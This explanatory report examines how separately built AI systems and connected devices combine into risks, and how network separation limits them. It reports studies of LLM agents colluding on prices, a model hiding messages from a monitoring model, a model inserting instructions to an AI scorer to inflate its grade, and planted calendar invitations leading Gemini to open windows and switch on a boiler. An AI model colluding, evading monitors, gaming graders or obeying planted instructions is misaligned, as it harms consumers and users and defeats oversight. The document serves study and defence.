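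Specialising agents separately can itself cause miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on an American driving rule, to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule, to move left. In simulations where both had to make way, they failed to clear a path 31 times out of 40. Two copies without the special training failed only twice. Each specialised model followed its own rule correctly, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem. The experiment was small and used old models, and in practice a developer could easily train both models on the local rule. But two companies that specialise their systems separately may not discover a mismatch until the systems interact.

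Even simple programs can create runaway loops when they react to each other. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until one listed a biology textbook for nearly $24 million. Nobody was hurt, but similar loops could do damage in financial markets or power grids.

A group may also behave as if it had a goal that nobody gave it. Hammond and colleagues imagine a set of moderation programs on a social network, each of which works only to filter unwanted posts or keep users interested. Together, the programs might steadily shift users' political views. This remains speculative, and in February 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which a group of advanced AI agents had acted like a single agent in a way that posed an obvious risk.

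### Programs that keep prices high

Researchers have studied collusion most thoroughly in markets. When two sellers compete in a single round, there is a price at which neither could earn more by changing only its own price. Economists treat this as the competitive price. Over many rounds, both sellers can earn more by keeping prices higher, provided each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. Agreeing to do this is usually illegal.

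Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that pricing programs in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to and they could communicate only through prices. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how much profit to expect from each choice. They seemed to punish price cuts by lowering their own prices for several rounds before gradually returning to the higher level.

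This experiment is especially relevant to narrow AI because a Q-learning program of this kind can only set prices. It has no knowledge of cartels and can't message a rival. But the programs needed very long training, and *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) notes that later studies found the result sensitive to the programs' settings and the structure of the market.

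There is also evidence from real markets. Starting in 2017, many German petrol stations adopted pricing software. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised profit margins by 28% in areas with two competing stations, and by 9% across all areas with any competition. Margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted it, which suggests that the programs were reacting to one another. The researchers could not observe collusion directly, so they inferred it from the margins.

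Language models reach high prices without the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each round, the agents saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and their own sales, read the notes they had written earlier, and set a new price. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating with the other seller. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions.

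Prices ended up above the competitive level under both sets of instructions. They were higher when the instructions repeated the importance of profit, and lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans for mentions of price wars and found them in only 239 of 88,419 sentences. Of those, 221 leaned towards avoiding a price war, and about 60% of the 221 came from agents with the higher-price instructions. The researchers then restarted the market at various points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This led the agent to set substantially higher prices, so such plans can push prices up.

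The problem has persisted as models have improved. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the agents charged 1.79 on average. That is about 22% above the competitive price of 1.47, while a monopolist would have charged 1.92. Asking a model whether it would collude would not have revealed this. When the researchers asked GPT-4 in a chat whether it would help form a cartel, it refused and said this was illegal.

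LLM agents can also collude by dividing markets between them, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they sold several products and chose how much of each to sell.

The way a company sets up its agents can matter as much as the model it chooses. Bichler and colleagues studied agents selling identical goods, a market where competition usually pushes prices down almost to cost. Agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Other agents saw only summaries and, once every 25 rounds, chose a range of prices with a probability for each. Their prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an inspector who checked only the model and its instructions would miss an important cause of high prices.

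### Composites that people can follow

Those who favour separate systems have answers to the problem of combination. Aguirre doesn't object to general ability in a group of systems as such. *Engineering the future* supports "composite systems", in which AI models and ordinary programs work together, and says that the whole may be both highly general and highly capable. It attaches conditions:

- No single component comes close to AGI, although people may be unable to see how some components work internally.
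- The components work together in ways that people can monitor and understand, even if the systems could exchange information more efficiently in a form people can't read.
- People make the important decisions, and any component that acts by itself has guaranteed limits.

Aguirre concedes that such a composite may take more engineering effort to build than one enormous neural network. He therefore wants the law to limit how much computation can be used in training, which would remove the easier option.

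Many products today would fail the first condition. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, for example, is made of parts whose exchanges people can read, but each part can be a leading general model.

The second condition is that messages mean what they appear to mean. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one language model hid a message in ordinary-looking text for another to decode, while a third, equally capable model watched for hidden messages. GPT-4 got messages past the watcher 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5, and the much older GPT-2 could not do it at all. The researchers had told the models to hide messages, so the result doesn't show that models would do so unprompted. Designers can reduce the risk by letting components exchange only numbers or fixed forms, which leave less room for hidden content. This suits narrow systems well, since a hurricane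 model, for example, only needs to send a storm's position, strength and size.

People must also be able to keep up with the messages these systems send each other. If a composite sends 10,000 internal messages a day and a person needs a minute to check each one, checking them all would take about 21 people working eight-hour days. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a very capable network might overwhelm or manipulate its human checkers. The practical solution is to have people check only the most important decisions, but then another program must select those decisions, and its mistakes become especially dangerous.

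Finally, guarantees have to cover the whole composite. In the five-step example, nobody could have worked out what the chain could do from a reliable failure rate for each system. A guarantee for a composite also stops being valid when somebody connects the composite to something new.

### Systems that check one another

Drexler replies that if the systems differ from one another and have limited roles, one can propose a plan, another can look for faults in it and a third can predict its effects. He argues that designers can avoid collusion by choosing what information each system gets and what it is rewarded for. Tomašev and colleagues partly agree. They think a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate exchanges between agents more easily than an AGI's hidden workings.

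Recent pricing experiments give some idea of which differences between agents help prevent collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a simulated market, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
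|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that was still learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that had stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
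| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in aims, data or method weakened collusion considerably, which supports Drexler. A difference in size had almost no effect, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Collusion increased with a third agent, then fell with a fourth and fifth. So a company that wants systems to check one another should use systems with different training data and methods, not just a large and a small version of the same model. A narrow system has an advantage here because it may work very differently from a language model.

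Keppo and colleagues studied pricing, though, and did not test whether the same differences would stop agents from hiding a dangerous plan. That should be easier to prevent than price collusion in one respect. Pricing agents collude because both profit, but a designer can reward a checker for finding faults and give it nothing when the plan goes ahead.

Checkers also have to be hard to fool. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 120 documents about how people manipulate AI systems, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another AI would do the scoring, the model included an instruction to the scorer in 4% of cases. This produced a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. The model never did this when told a person would score the reviews. A narrow checker that accepts only a molecule's structure or a set of measurements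 couldn't be fooled this way, because it can't read instructions.

A second checker also adds little if it misses the same errors as the first, which is likely when both come from the same base model. A shared base model may help agents predict one another, which could make collusion easier.

Drexler's reply is therefore strongest within a single organisation that can choose different suppliers, control access to information and reward fault-finding. In an open market of agents, nobody makes those choices for the whole group. Each business picks its own system, and many may pick the same one because it is the best or the cheapest.

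## How connected devices undo the separation

Businesses connect AI agents so that the agents can do a job together, whereas household devices are usually connected so that their owners can control them from a phone. The Internet of Things consists of everyday and industrial devices that sense or act on the physical world and connect to networks. Most of these devices have a single purpose, such as vacuuming or locking a door, so a house full of them looks well separated. The Internet of Things objection to keeping systems separate is that if the devices share a network or an account, an intruder may be able to use all of them.

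### Who has made the objection

As early as 2016, the computer-security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, on Schneier on Security, that connected devices were becoming parts of one robot. Sensors are the internet's eyes and ears, actuators (motors, locks, heaters and anything else that changes the physical world) are its hands and feet, and the computers between them interpret the data and decide what to do. "We're building a world-sized robot, and we don't even realize it", Schneier wrote. Much of the robot's brain is in the cloud (companies' data centres) rather than in the devices.

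Connected devices can act on the physical world, which makes the objection more serious than a complaint about privacy. *Click Here to Kill Everyone*, on Schneier on Security, points out that people buy a smart thermostat to control the furnace, not to record the temperature. In an interview on the same site, *Bruce Schneier on New Security Threats from the Internet of Things*, Schneier said his main worry was the "emergent properties" of a world of connected devices, effects that nobody can predict or prepare for.

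Turchin and Denkenberger worry about a computer virus that contains some narrow AI. It would need only enough skill to trick people into installing it and to adapt itself to many kinds of hardware, not general intelligence. Krakovna says that developers should keep a system that approaches general intelligence off the internet, but that isolation is difficult for large systems because they run on clusters of machines or in the cloud, and that many researchers would be tempted to skip such an inconvenient precaution.

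Stephen Balkam, the head of an online safety charity, asked in the World Economic Forum's *What happens when the Internet of Things becomes artificially intelligent?* whether billions of connected devices might together form a "Conscious Web".

These writers make two different claims. The access claim is that connection lets a fault, an attacker or a capable AI reach many devices. The merger claim is that connected devices become a single intelligence. Schneier's image of a robot can suggest either, and people who repeat it often switch between them. A lot of evidence supports the access claim, but it barely supports the merger claim.

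### What single-purpose devices share

Devices with nothing in common in what they do can still have several things in common in how people reach them.

| What the devices share | Its purpose | Who might reach the devices through it |
|---|---|---|
| Local network | Gives a home's devices one internet connection | Anything that joins the network, including a visitor's phone |
| Hub | Lets devices that use different radio signals work together | Whoever controls the hub |
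| Cloud account | Lets the owner control devices from anywhere | Anyone who has the password, and any app the owner has linked |
| Maker's servers | Carry commands and data between device and owner | The maker, and anyone the servers mistake for an owner |
| Update service | Installs new software | The maker, and anyone who breaks into the service |
| AI assistant | Operates devices on request | The owner, and anyone whose text the assistant mistakes for a request |

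A camera and an oven from different makers may share only the home network. Two vacuum cleaners on different continents may well share a maker's server, which can matter more than sharing a home network.

In early 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer a new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. Using an AI coding assistant, Azdoufal worked out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and obtained the digital token that proved ownership. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the servers then treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Azdoufal could have watched live video, switched on microphones and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes, but reported the problem instead. DJI says it has fixed the flaw, and it promised Azdoufal a $30,000 reward, according to DroneDJ's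 *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026).

By the standards of an AI test, the vacuum is a narrow system because it only finds its way around a room and cleans the floor. But it needs a camera and a map to do that, and whoever controls the vacuum gets access to both. The flaw was on DJI's side, so the owners could have done nothing about it, however carefully they had set up their homes.

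A local network or a hub only passes messages along, so an intruder has to know how to operate each device. The AI assistant, unlike everything else in the table, has already learned what a boiler and a lock do, and it can turn a vague request into the right commands for both. Shared protocols for connecting agents to tools also make it easy to add another device.

### Twelve devices and one assistant

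Suppose a home has twelve devices in four groups, and the groups have no connection to one another:

- three cameras
- a thermostat, a boiler and a motor that opens a window
- a television, a speaker and a digital photo frame
- a vacuum, an oven and a washing machine

One measure of how connected the devices are is the number of ordered pairs in which one device can send something to another. Order matters because a camera that can reach the oven poses a different risk from an oven that can reach the camera. Each of the twelve devices could in principle reach eleven others, which makes 12 × 11 = 132 pairs. In the isolated groups, each device reaches only the two others in its group, which leaves 12 × 2 = 24 pairs, or 18% of the total.

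Now the owner gives one AI assistant access to all four groups. Anything a camera sends to the assistant could affect the commands the assistant sends to the oven, so all 132 pairs become reachable. No device has gained an ability, and testing any one of them would give the same result as before.

The total depends on how much access the assistant has.

| Assistant's access | Reachable pairs |
|---|---|
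| No groups, or only one | 24 |
| Two groups | 42 |
| Three groups | 78 |
| All four groups | 132 |
| Receives data from all four, but can command only one | 51 |

The last group the owner connects adds 54 pairs, three times as many as the first link between two groups. The owner may not notice this, since each device takes the same few taps on a phone to add. The bottom row is more encouraging, because an assistant that receives data from everything but can operate only, say, the television group opens far fewer paths than one that can operate everything.

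Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of breaking directly into any given device, independently of the others, and can then use every path from that device. In an isolated group of three, the attacker's chance of reaching a particular device in a year is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. When the assistant connects all twelve devices, the attacker can start from any of them, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. If the attacker can also break into the assistant directly, with the same 1% chance, it rises to about 12%.

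These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because a device that can be reached can't necessarily be controlled. The assistant may ignore what the camera sends it, and experiments are needed to find out whether real assistants do.

### How a calendar invitation opened a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested this on Google's Gemini assistants, which were already in public use. In these assistants, one language model acted as an orchestrator and handed work to separate agents for email, the calendar, stored files and Google Home, which controls household devices. The calendar agent could not operate a boiler, but the orchestrator read the calendar agent's results and could then send commands to the home agent.

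The researchers planted instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. When the user later asked an everyday question, such as what meetings were coming up, the assistant read the planted text and acted on it. In the demonstrations, it opened windows and switched on a boiler in an apartment. In other scenarios, it deleted calendar events, revealed the user's location or started a video stream of the user. The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios in all, on the web, phone and Google Assistant versions, using only their own accounts.

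The window motor had no flaw in these tests, so someone checking its security would have found nothing to repair. The motor carried out a proper command from an assistant that its owner had authorised.

The study also rated 73% of the threats it analysed as posing a high to critical risk. The researchers scored each threat for its likely damage and for how practical it was, given the equipment, skill and time an attacker would need, so the 73% is not a success rate. On the scale for physical safety, switching on a boiler counted as moderate damage and opening a window as severe, because a burglar might climb in. The highest level was for threats to life, such as taking over a moving car. The researchers chose both the threats and the scale, so the figure is an informed opinion and much weaker evidence than the demonstrations themselves.

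Nassi and colleagues told Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It then made the assistant ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, tightened its handling of links and improved the classifiers that look for planted instructions. The researchers estimated that defences of this kind could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had sent it videos of them working.

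These defences leave the connection in place and put checks on it. Confirmation is probably the strongest, because a person who hasn't asked for a window to be opened is likely to say no. It works less well if the assistant asks so often that people approve without reading. A classifier will miss some planted text, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until it gets through.

### What attackers have done with connected devices

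A botnet is a large group of devices that someone has secretly taken over and can command together. Botnets are the best evidence for the access claim because attackers have already taken over millions of single-purpose devices this way.

The Mirai botnet appeared in August 2016 and consisted mostly of home routers, cameras and similar devices. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, followed it for seven months and measured a peak of 600,000 infections. Bursztein, one of the researchers, later reported in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that it initially doubled in size every 76 minutes and had infected about 65,000 devices by the end of its first day. Many of these devices still had their factory passwords.

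Mirai's operators used it to flood websites with enough traffic to take them offline. The attack on the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs peaked at 623 gigabits per second. In October 2016 another attack hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites by name, and people lost access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter, among others. Bursztein thinks the attackers were targeting gaming services and disrupted the famous sites unintentionally. The sites of largely unrelated companies became unreachable together because they all used Dyn, which makes this a common-cause failure.

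A month later, 900,000 routers belonging to customers of Deutsche Telekom, a German internet provider, went offline. This time the outage was unintended. An attacker was trying to take over the routers quietly with a variant of Mirai, but a bug in the program disabled them instead. So connection can spread a mistake as widely as an attack.

Later botnets have been much larger.

| Botnet | Period | Estimated devices | Some known uses |
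|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 2016 | Over 600,000 | Flooding websites |
| BadBox 2.0 | 2025 | Over 10 million | Advertising fraud |
| Aisuru | 2025 | 1 to 4 million | Flooding websites |
| Kimwolf | 2025 to 2026 | Over 2 million | Flooding websites, advertising fraud, relaying other people's traffic |

The BadBox figure comes from Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025), which calls it the largest known botnet of internet-connected televisions. Criminals had put the harmful software on the devices before buyers opened the box, so careful setup could not have prevented the infection. The range for Aisuru is from Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*. It is wide because infected devices change internet addresses and many are off at any given moment, which makes them hard to count.

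KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the Kimwolf botnet reached devices that people had assumed were inaccessible from outside because they were behind home routers. About two-thirds of the devices in the botnet were television boxes. Kimwolf reached the home devices through services that rent out ordinary people's internet connections, often without their meaningful consent. In one scenario the site describes, a guest joins a home's Wi-Fi with a phone that has such a service hidden in an app. By the time the guest leaves, the host's photo frame and television box are part of the botnet, though neither person has done anything unusual.

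Law enforcement has had some success against botnets, though it is hard to say how much. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had infected over three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Cloudflare (2026), a company that shields websites from DDoS attacks, blocked 805 attacks of more than a terabit (a thousand gigabits) per second from April to June and 251 from July to September, and thinks the fall may reflect the March operation. But its report for the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026), counted 935 such attacks, which leaves about 130 for January to March, so the number rose sixfold just after the operation before it fell. New botnets have also appeared. Ten years after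 Mirai, traffic that Cloudflare classes as Mirai's type still made up 46.5% of the data it blocked at the network level in the third quarter of 2026.

Most of the harm so far has been lost service, fraud and repair bills. Some victims of the four botnets reported losses of tens of thousands of dollars. This is far from a global catastrophe, mainly because televisions and cameras can't do much physical damage.

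### A capable AI with access to devices

The access claim also covers AI systems that reach devices, but there is much less direct evidence for that part. The operators of these botnets didn't need AI to run them. It is unclear whether an AI could do what they did, or how much worse the result could be.

A botnet doesn't need a large staff. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old in May 2026 on suspicion of building and running the Kimwolf botnet. If the suspicion is correct, one person commanded millions of devices. General models already find security holes, and an AI coding assistant helped Azdoufal with the vacuum. A very capable agent with internet access and a harmful aim could very likely build and run a botnet too.

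In that situation, the devices' narrowness gives little protection, because the intruder does the planning. The same applies to a narrow AI system that accepts commands over a network. Its limits reduce what an intruder can do with it, but they don't limit the intruder's intelligence. A world with only narrow systems would have fewer intruders of this kind, although human intruders would remain.

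According to Turchin and Denkenberger, the size of the danger depends on how many devices a program can reach and how powerful each one is. A program that reached nuclear weapon controls would need only a few. One that reached household devices would need a vast number, and even then might do little more than flood websites. When they wrote, they thought few computer systems could directly hurt people, but they expected automation to create many more. They judged that a software attack on billions of advanced, largely autonomous robots might cause human extinction. Far fewer such robots exist today. By this argument, the objection gets stronger as people put computers in control of more powerful machines, even if AI stops improving.

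The variety of connected devices offers some protection, because an attacker who wants to reach all of them has to deal with many makers' hardware. Bursztein found that different versions of Mirai infected quite different ranges of devices, and that very few versions grew large enough to take down major websites. The virus Turchin and Denkenberger describe is more dangerous than Mirai because it could adapt to new hardware by itself, which would remove much of the protection that variety offers.

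### Whether the devices could merge into one mind

None of this shows that connected devices would become a single intelligence. The botnets joined millions of devices under one command, sometimes for months, and the devices did what their operators told them. This is only weak evidence against a merger, because nobody designed the botnets to think.

The better argument against merger is that most devices contribute very little computation. They mainly contribute traffic, and a million of them sending it at once can overwhelm a website. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* links the largest attack of 2025, which reached 31.4 terabits per second, to the Aisuru botnet. If all of Aisuru's one to four million devices took part, each sent an average of between 8 and 31 megabits per second, about what a home internet connection can upload.

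Even millions of hijacked devices would provide little computing power compared with what large AI companies have. Suppose each of three million devices can spare ten billion operations a second, a generous estimate for a camera or a router. Together they could do 3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A modern AI chip in a data centre does about 10¹⁵, so the devices would be equivalent to roughly 30 chips, while large AI companies have hundreds of thousands.

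At that speed, the devices would need about 39 days to reach 10²³ operations, the EU's rough threshold for a general-purpose model. Reaching 10²⁶, which is closer to what a leading model needs, would take more than a century. Both estimates assume perfect coordination. In reality, training would take much longer, because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and they do so over links more than a hundred thousand times faster than a home connection.

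Running a finished model is easier than training one, but it would still be very slow across many small devices. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. If each device has a gigabyte to spare, the model has to be spread over 1,000 devices, and the computation for each word or part of a word must pass through all of them in turn. With a delay of a twentieth of a second between devices, each pass takes 50 seconds. An answer of 500 words would need about 700 passes, which would take nearly ten hours. The devices could work on many answers at once, but an AI that thinks this slowly could not outwit anyone. A capable AI trying to get more computers would do better to break into a data centre.

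These calculations don't apply to every device. Driverless cars, high-end phones and advanced robots have much more powerful computers, and small models are improving. If each device ran a capable model, the network might become a patchwork AGI. That would depend on the models and on whatever coordinates them, so connecting even a million simple devices, such as light bulbs, would not bring it closer.

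Balkam's argument rests on consciousness instead of computation. It draws on an idea associated with the philosopher David Chalmers, that anything might be conscious if the information it contains is interconnected and organised enough. It also recalls Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who imagined a layer of thought surrounding the Earth. Balkam found the prospect more hopeful than alarming. Even if the idea is right, it has little bearing on safety, because consciousness and ability are different things. A network of thermostats might be conscious but unable to plan, and we can tell that AlphaZero is good at chess without knowing whether it is conscious.

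A house full of devices behaves like a single intelligent system only when one capable model operates all of them. Schneier later predicted in *A Robot the Size of the World* that people would connect language models to sensors and actuators, and home assistants are an early case. The model was already intelligent before it was connected, and the devices, which remain separate, let it sense and act in the home. For risk assessment, twelve narrow devices under one general assistant are a general system with twelve tools.

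### What weakens the objection

The access claim holds only if the device is connected and shares something with other devices. Owners and makers can often avoid one or both conditions.

A washing machine can wash clothes without a network. If six of the twelve devices in the example never connect to anything, an assistant with access to the other six makes only 6 × 5 = 30 pairs reachable, six more than the 24 in the original isolated groups. The owner gives up very little, because the assistant still works with the devices where it is most useful. *Click Here to Kill Everyone* argues for something similar on a larger scale, by connecting fewer things and relying less on central systems.

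Other devices need outside information but don't need a shared account. A motor that closes a window when it rains can use its own rain sensor. If it needs a forecast, it can read one that a weather service publishes for everyone. The forecast is only a few numbers, and the weather service has no way to make the motor open the window. If the owner instead links the motor to an assistant that also reads email, the window will still close when it rains, but a stranger's email might open it.

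A device that never connects can't get security updates, though it also needs them much less. The worst case is a device that stays connected after its maker has stopped updating it. After the Deutsche Telekom failure, Bursztein recommended that makers of connected devices install security updates automatically, because owners rarely do it themselves. But automatic updates also create a shared route into every device of a given model, so the maker has to guard the update service very carefully.

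Some jobs can't be done offline. A television box needs the internet to stream films, and such boxes made up most of Kimwolf. A security camera has to send its picture over the internet if its owner wants to see the front door from another city. The objection still mostly applies to devices like these, unless there is a barrier between them and the rest of the network.

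## Enforcing separation on a network

Network engineers have kept systems apart since long before modern AI, and most of their methods work on AI systems too. The steps are best taken in this order, because each one leaves less to do in the next:

1. List every system and every connection, including shared accounts and the channels that deliver updates.
2. Remove the connections nobody needs.
3. Divide the remaining systems into segments.
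4. Between segments, permit only traffic that somebody has named in advance.
5. Limit what each AI system may command.
6. Keep logs, test the barriers, and test them again after every update.

Commands need limits because a permitted connection can still carry a harmful command, as happened with the calendar invitation that opened a window.

### Listing the connections and removing some

Suppose a small hospital has two AI systems. A narrow one looks for fractures in X-rays, and an assistant built on a general model schedules operations. The hospital also has networked infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients' veins, and networked heating. Part of its list might look like this.

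| Connection | Purpose | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray machine to fracture reader | Sends images | Keep |
| Fracture reader to patient records | Sends findings | Keep |
| Fracture reader to its maker's servers | Fetches updates | Open only while staff install an update |
| Assistant to operating timetable | Books and moves operations | Keep |
| Assistant to staff email | Reads surgeons' requests | Keep, without permission to send |
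| Assistant to heating controls | Warms a theatre before an operation | Remove |
| Pump maker's remote account | Repairs pumps | Open only during a repair |
| Visitors' Wi-Fi to hospital systems | None | Remove |

The hospital loses almost nothing by cutting the assistant off from the heating system, because the system can read the timetable and warm the right room without commands from anyone.

The difficult part is making the list complete. Palo Alto Networks' *2025 Report Exposes Widespread Device Security Risks* (2025) describes over 27 million devices on the networks of 1,803 business customers. The average network had about 35,000 devices of 80 types, and 32.5% of all devices were outside the control of the company's IT staff. Because nobody can write sensible rules for a device they don't know about, a cautious default is to give any unrecognised device its own segment, with no access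 to anything, until somebody identifies it.

Accounts need their own entries. Two devices in different buildings are connected if one password opens both.

### Dividing a network into segments

Devices in the same segment can usually talk to one another directly. Traffic between segments has to pass through a firewall, which forwards or drops it according to rules. An intruder who takes over a visitor's phone can attack other phones on the visitors' Wi-Fi but can't send anything to an infusion pump. Many home routers offer a simple version of this, a guest network for visitors or untrusted devices.

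Many organisations haven't done this well. Palo Alto Networks found poor segmentation in 77.74% of its customers' networks. It calls a subnet (a small division of a network) poorly segmented if neither ordinary computers nor Internet of Things devices make up more than 55% of its devices. This is an odd measure, because a subnet with 60% cameras and 40% laptops would pass even though the cameras could reach the laptops. It also leaves out the rules for traffic between subnets, which matter just as much. The 77.74% probably includes any network with some failing subnets.

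In the same data, 48.2% of the connections from Internet of Things devices to company computers came from high-risk devices, and TechRadar's *Nearly half of network connections come from high-risk IoT and IT devices* adds that another 4% came from devices at critical risk. These devices had known weaknesses or poor settings. The percentages count connections, not devices, so a few busy cameras could account for many of the connections.

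Industrial networks have similar problems. Dragos, which protects them, found poor separation between office computers and industrial equipment in 81% of its assessments, according to *Launched*, which introduces its 2026 report. Both companies sell protection against the problems they measure, and their customers aren't a random sample. But the figures are high enough that poor separation is probably common even if both exaggerate it.

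Well-designed segments can still fail because staff need a way into them. In 73% of the incidents Dragos has handled, somebody had compromised the login details for a remote connection or for a jump host, a computer that staff must log in to before they can reach protected equipment. The firewall lets such an intruder through because the login is valid. Half of the industrial incidents covered in a survey of more than 330 professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, began with unauthorised access from outside, often through a supplier's remote maintenance, according to Channel Post MEA's *21.5% of Organizations Experienced an ICS/OT Cyber Incident in Past Year*. The hospital's decision to close the pump maker's account between repairs therefore guards against a common way in.

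Segmentation also does not control connections outside the building. Suppose a homeowner puts a camera and a door lock in separate segments, then links both to one AI assistant that operates them through their makers' servers. The router carries only traffic between each device and its maker's server, so a rule against traffic between the camera and the lock never applies.

Cisco's *The Segmentation Report 2026* (2026) warns that projects to segment a network often stall before they achieve what their owners wanted. Staff may then rely on a barrier that appears on the network diagram but isn't there yet.

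### Permitting only named traffic

An allow-list names the traffic that may pass and blocks everything else. Each rule gives a sender, a receiver and a type of traffic. The hospital's fracture reader needs only two permanent rules, one for images coming in from the X-ray machine and one for findings going out to patient records. An intruder who took over the reader could still falsify findings, but couldn't use it to contact the pumps or copy records to a server abroad.

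Allow-lists suit narrow systems much better than general ones. A system with one job usually needs few connections, and somebody can list them. A general assistant that searches the web may need to reach almost any address, so a list that lets it do its job blocks very little.

The difficulty is knowing what to write. A maker knows best what its device needs, and a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, gives makers a way to declare it. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, also known as RFC 8520, describe how this works:

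1. A device joins the network and sends a web address that its maker has built in.
2. A program called the MUD manager fetches a file from that address and checks the maker's digital signature.
3. The manager turns the file into rules for the router or switch.
4. The router or switch blocks any traffic the file doesn't mention.

Their example is a light bulb that people control from a phone. The bulb needs to contact one online service, which the phone uses to reach it. It doesn't need to contact a news site, a printer or the refrigerator, so blocking those connections doesn't affect the light. A printer's file could let anyone print but let only local computers open its settings page. The rules can also protect a device that no longer gets security updates, although Lear and colleagues say the rules can never replace those updates.

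Under the standard, the files are "not directives, but suggestions", and the local network administrator decides what to enforce. The standard isn't meant for general-purpose computers, because makers can't foresee how owners will use them. It also isn't enough for a single-purpose device that needs to contact many different places. A file can also permit traffic between all devices from the same maker, which could let a hijacked camera reach that maker's locks.

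Few makers use the standard. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found most commercial makers published no such files. In September 2026, *From Source Code to Network Profile* (Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues) still described adoption as limited. Writing a file takes detailed knowledge of the device, and in a large company that knowledge may be spread across several teams.

A network's owner can instead record what a device does and turn the recording into rules. One tool for this needs four to six months of traffic, and even then it can miss rare events. A device that contacts a backup server on one day a year has about an even chance of doing so during a six-month recording. If it doesn't, the rules will block the backup when someone needs it. A worse error occurs if an intruder already controls the device during the recording, because the rules will then permit the intruder's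 traffic. Lotto and colleagues propose extracting the rules from the device's source code, which also contains the rare cases. They have tried this only on small collections of ordinary Linux programs, and the method needs source code that buyers seldom have.

A device can also be made to misidentify itself. Most implementations let a device send the web address of its file without proving that the file belongs to it, and the files are public. In *FIDEM*, Lotto, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who takes over a tightly restricted device and makes it send the address of a file for a less restricted device from the same maker. The file's signature is genuine, so the manager accepts it and loosens the rules. The standard includes a safer method based on digital certificates, but the researchers knew of no available implementation that supports it. Their remedy requires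 the device to prove that it is entitled to its file, and on a cheap chip this added only about five thousandths of a second to joining the network.

### One-way gateways and physical disconnection

A firewall is a program that follows rules, so a mistake in the rules or a flaw in the program can let unwanted data through. A one-way gateway, or data diode, is harder to breach because its hardware can carry data only one way. The usual design has only a light source at the sending end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the receiving end, so nothing can travel back, whatever the software does.

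A power station can use a one-way link to send temperatures and pressures to its head office. Staff and AI systems there can then study live data from the turbines but can't send commands back. The link would also suit a narrow system that predicts when parts will wear out, since it only needs to receive measurements.

The gateway has drawbacks. The receiver can't report that a message got lost, so the sender has to number its messages or send them twice. Software updates can't come in through a gateway that points outwards, so staff may add a second connection for updates or remote repairs. The gateway then no longer protects anything that connection can reach. A gateway that points inwards, to deliver updates, stops data from leaking out but does not stop a harmful update from coming in.

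Physical disconnection goes further, with no cable or radio link to other networks. Its best-known failure is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. It got into Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control network had no internet connection. The worm could spread on USB sticks, and somebody probably carried it in, perhaps without knowing. It damaged many of the plant's centrifuges by changing their speed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings that the worm had recorded earlier.

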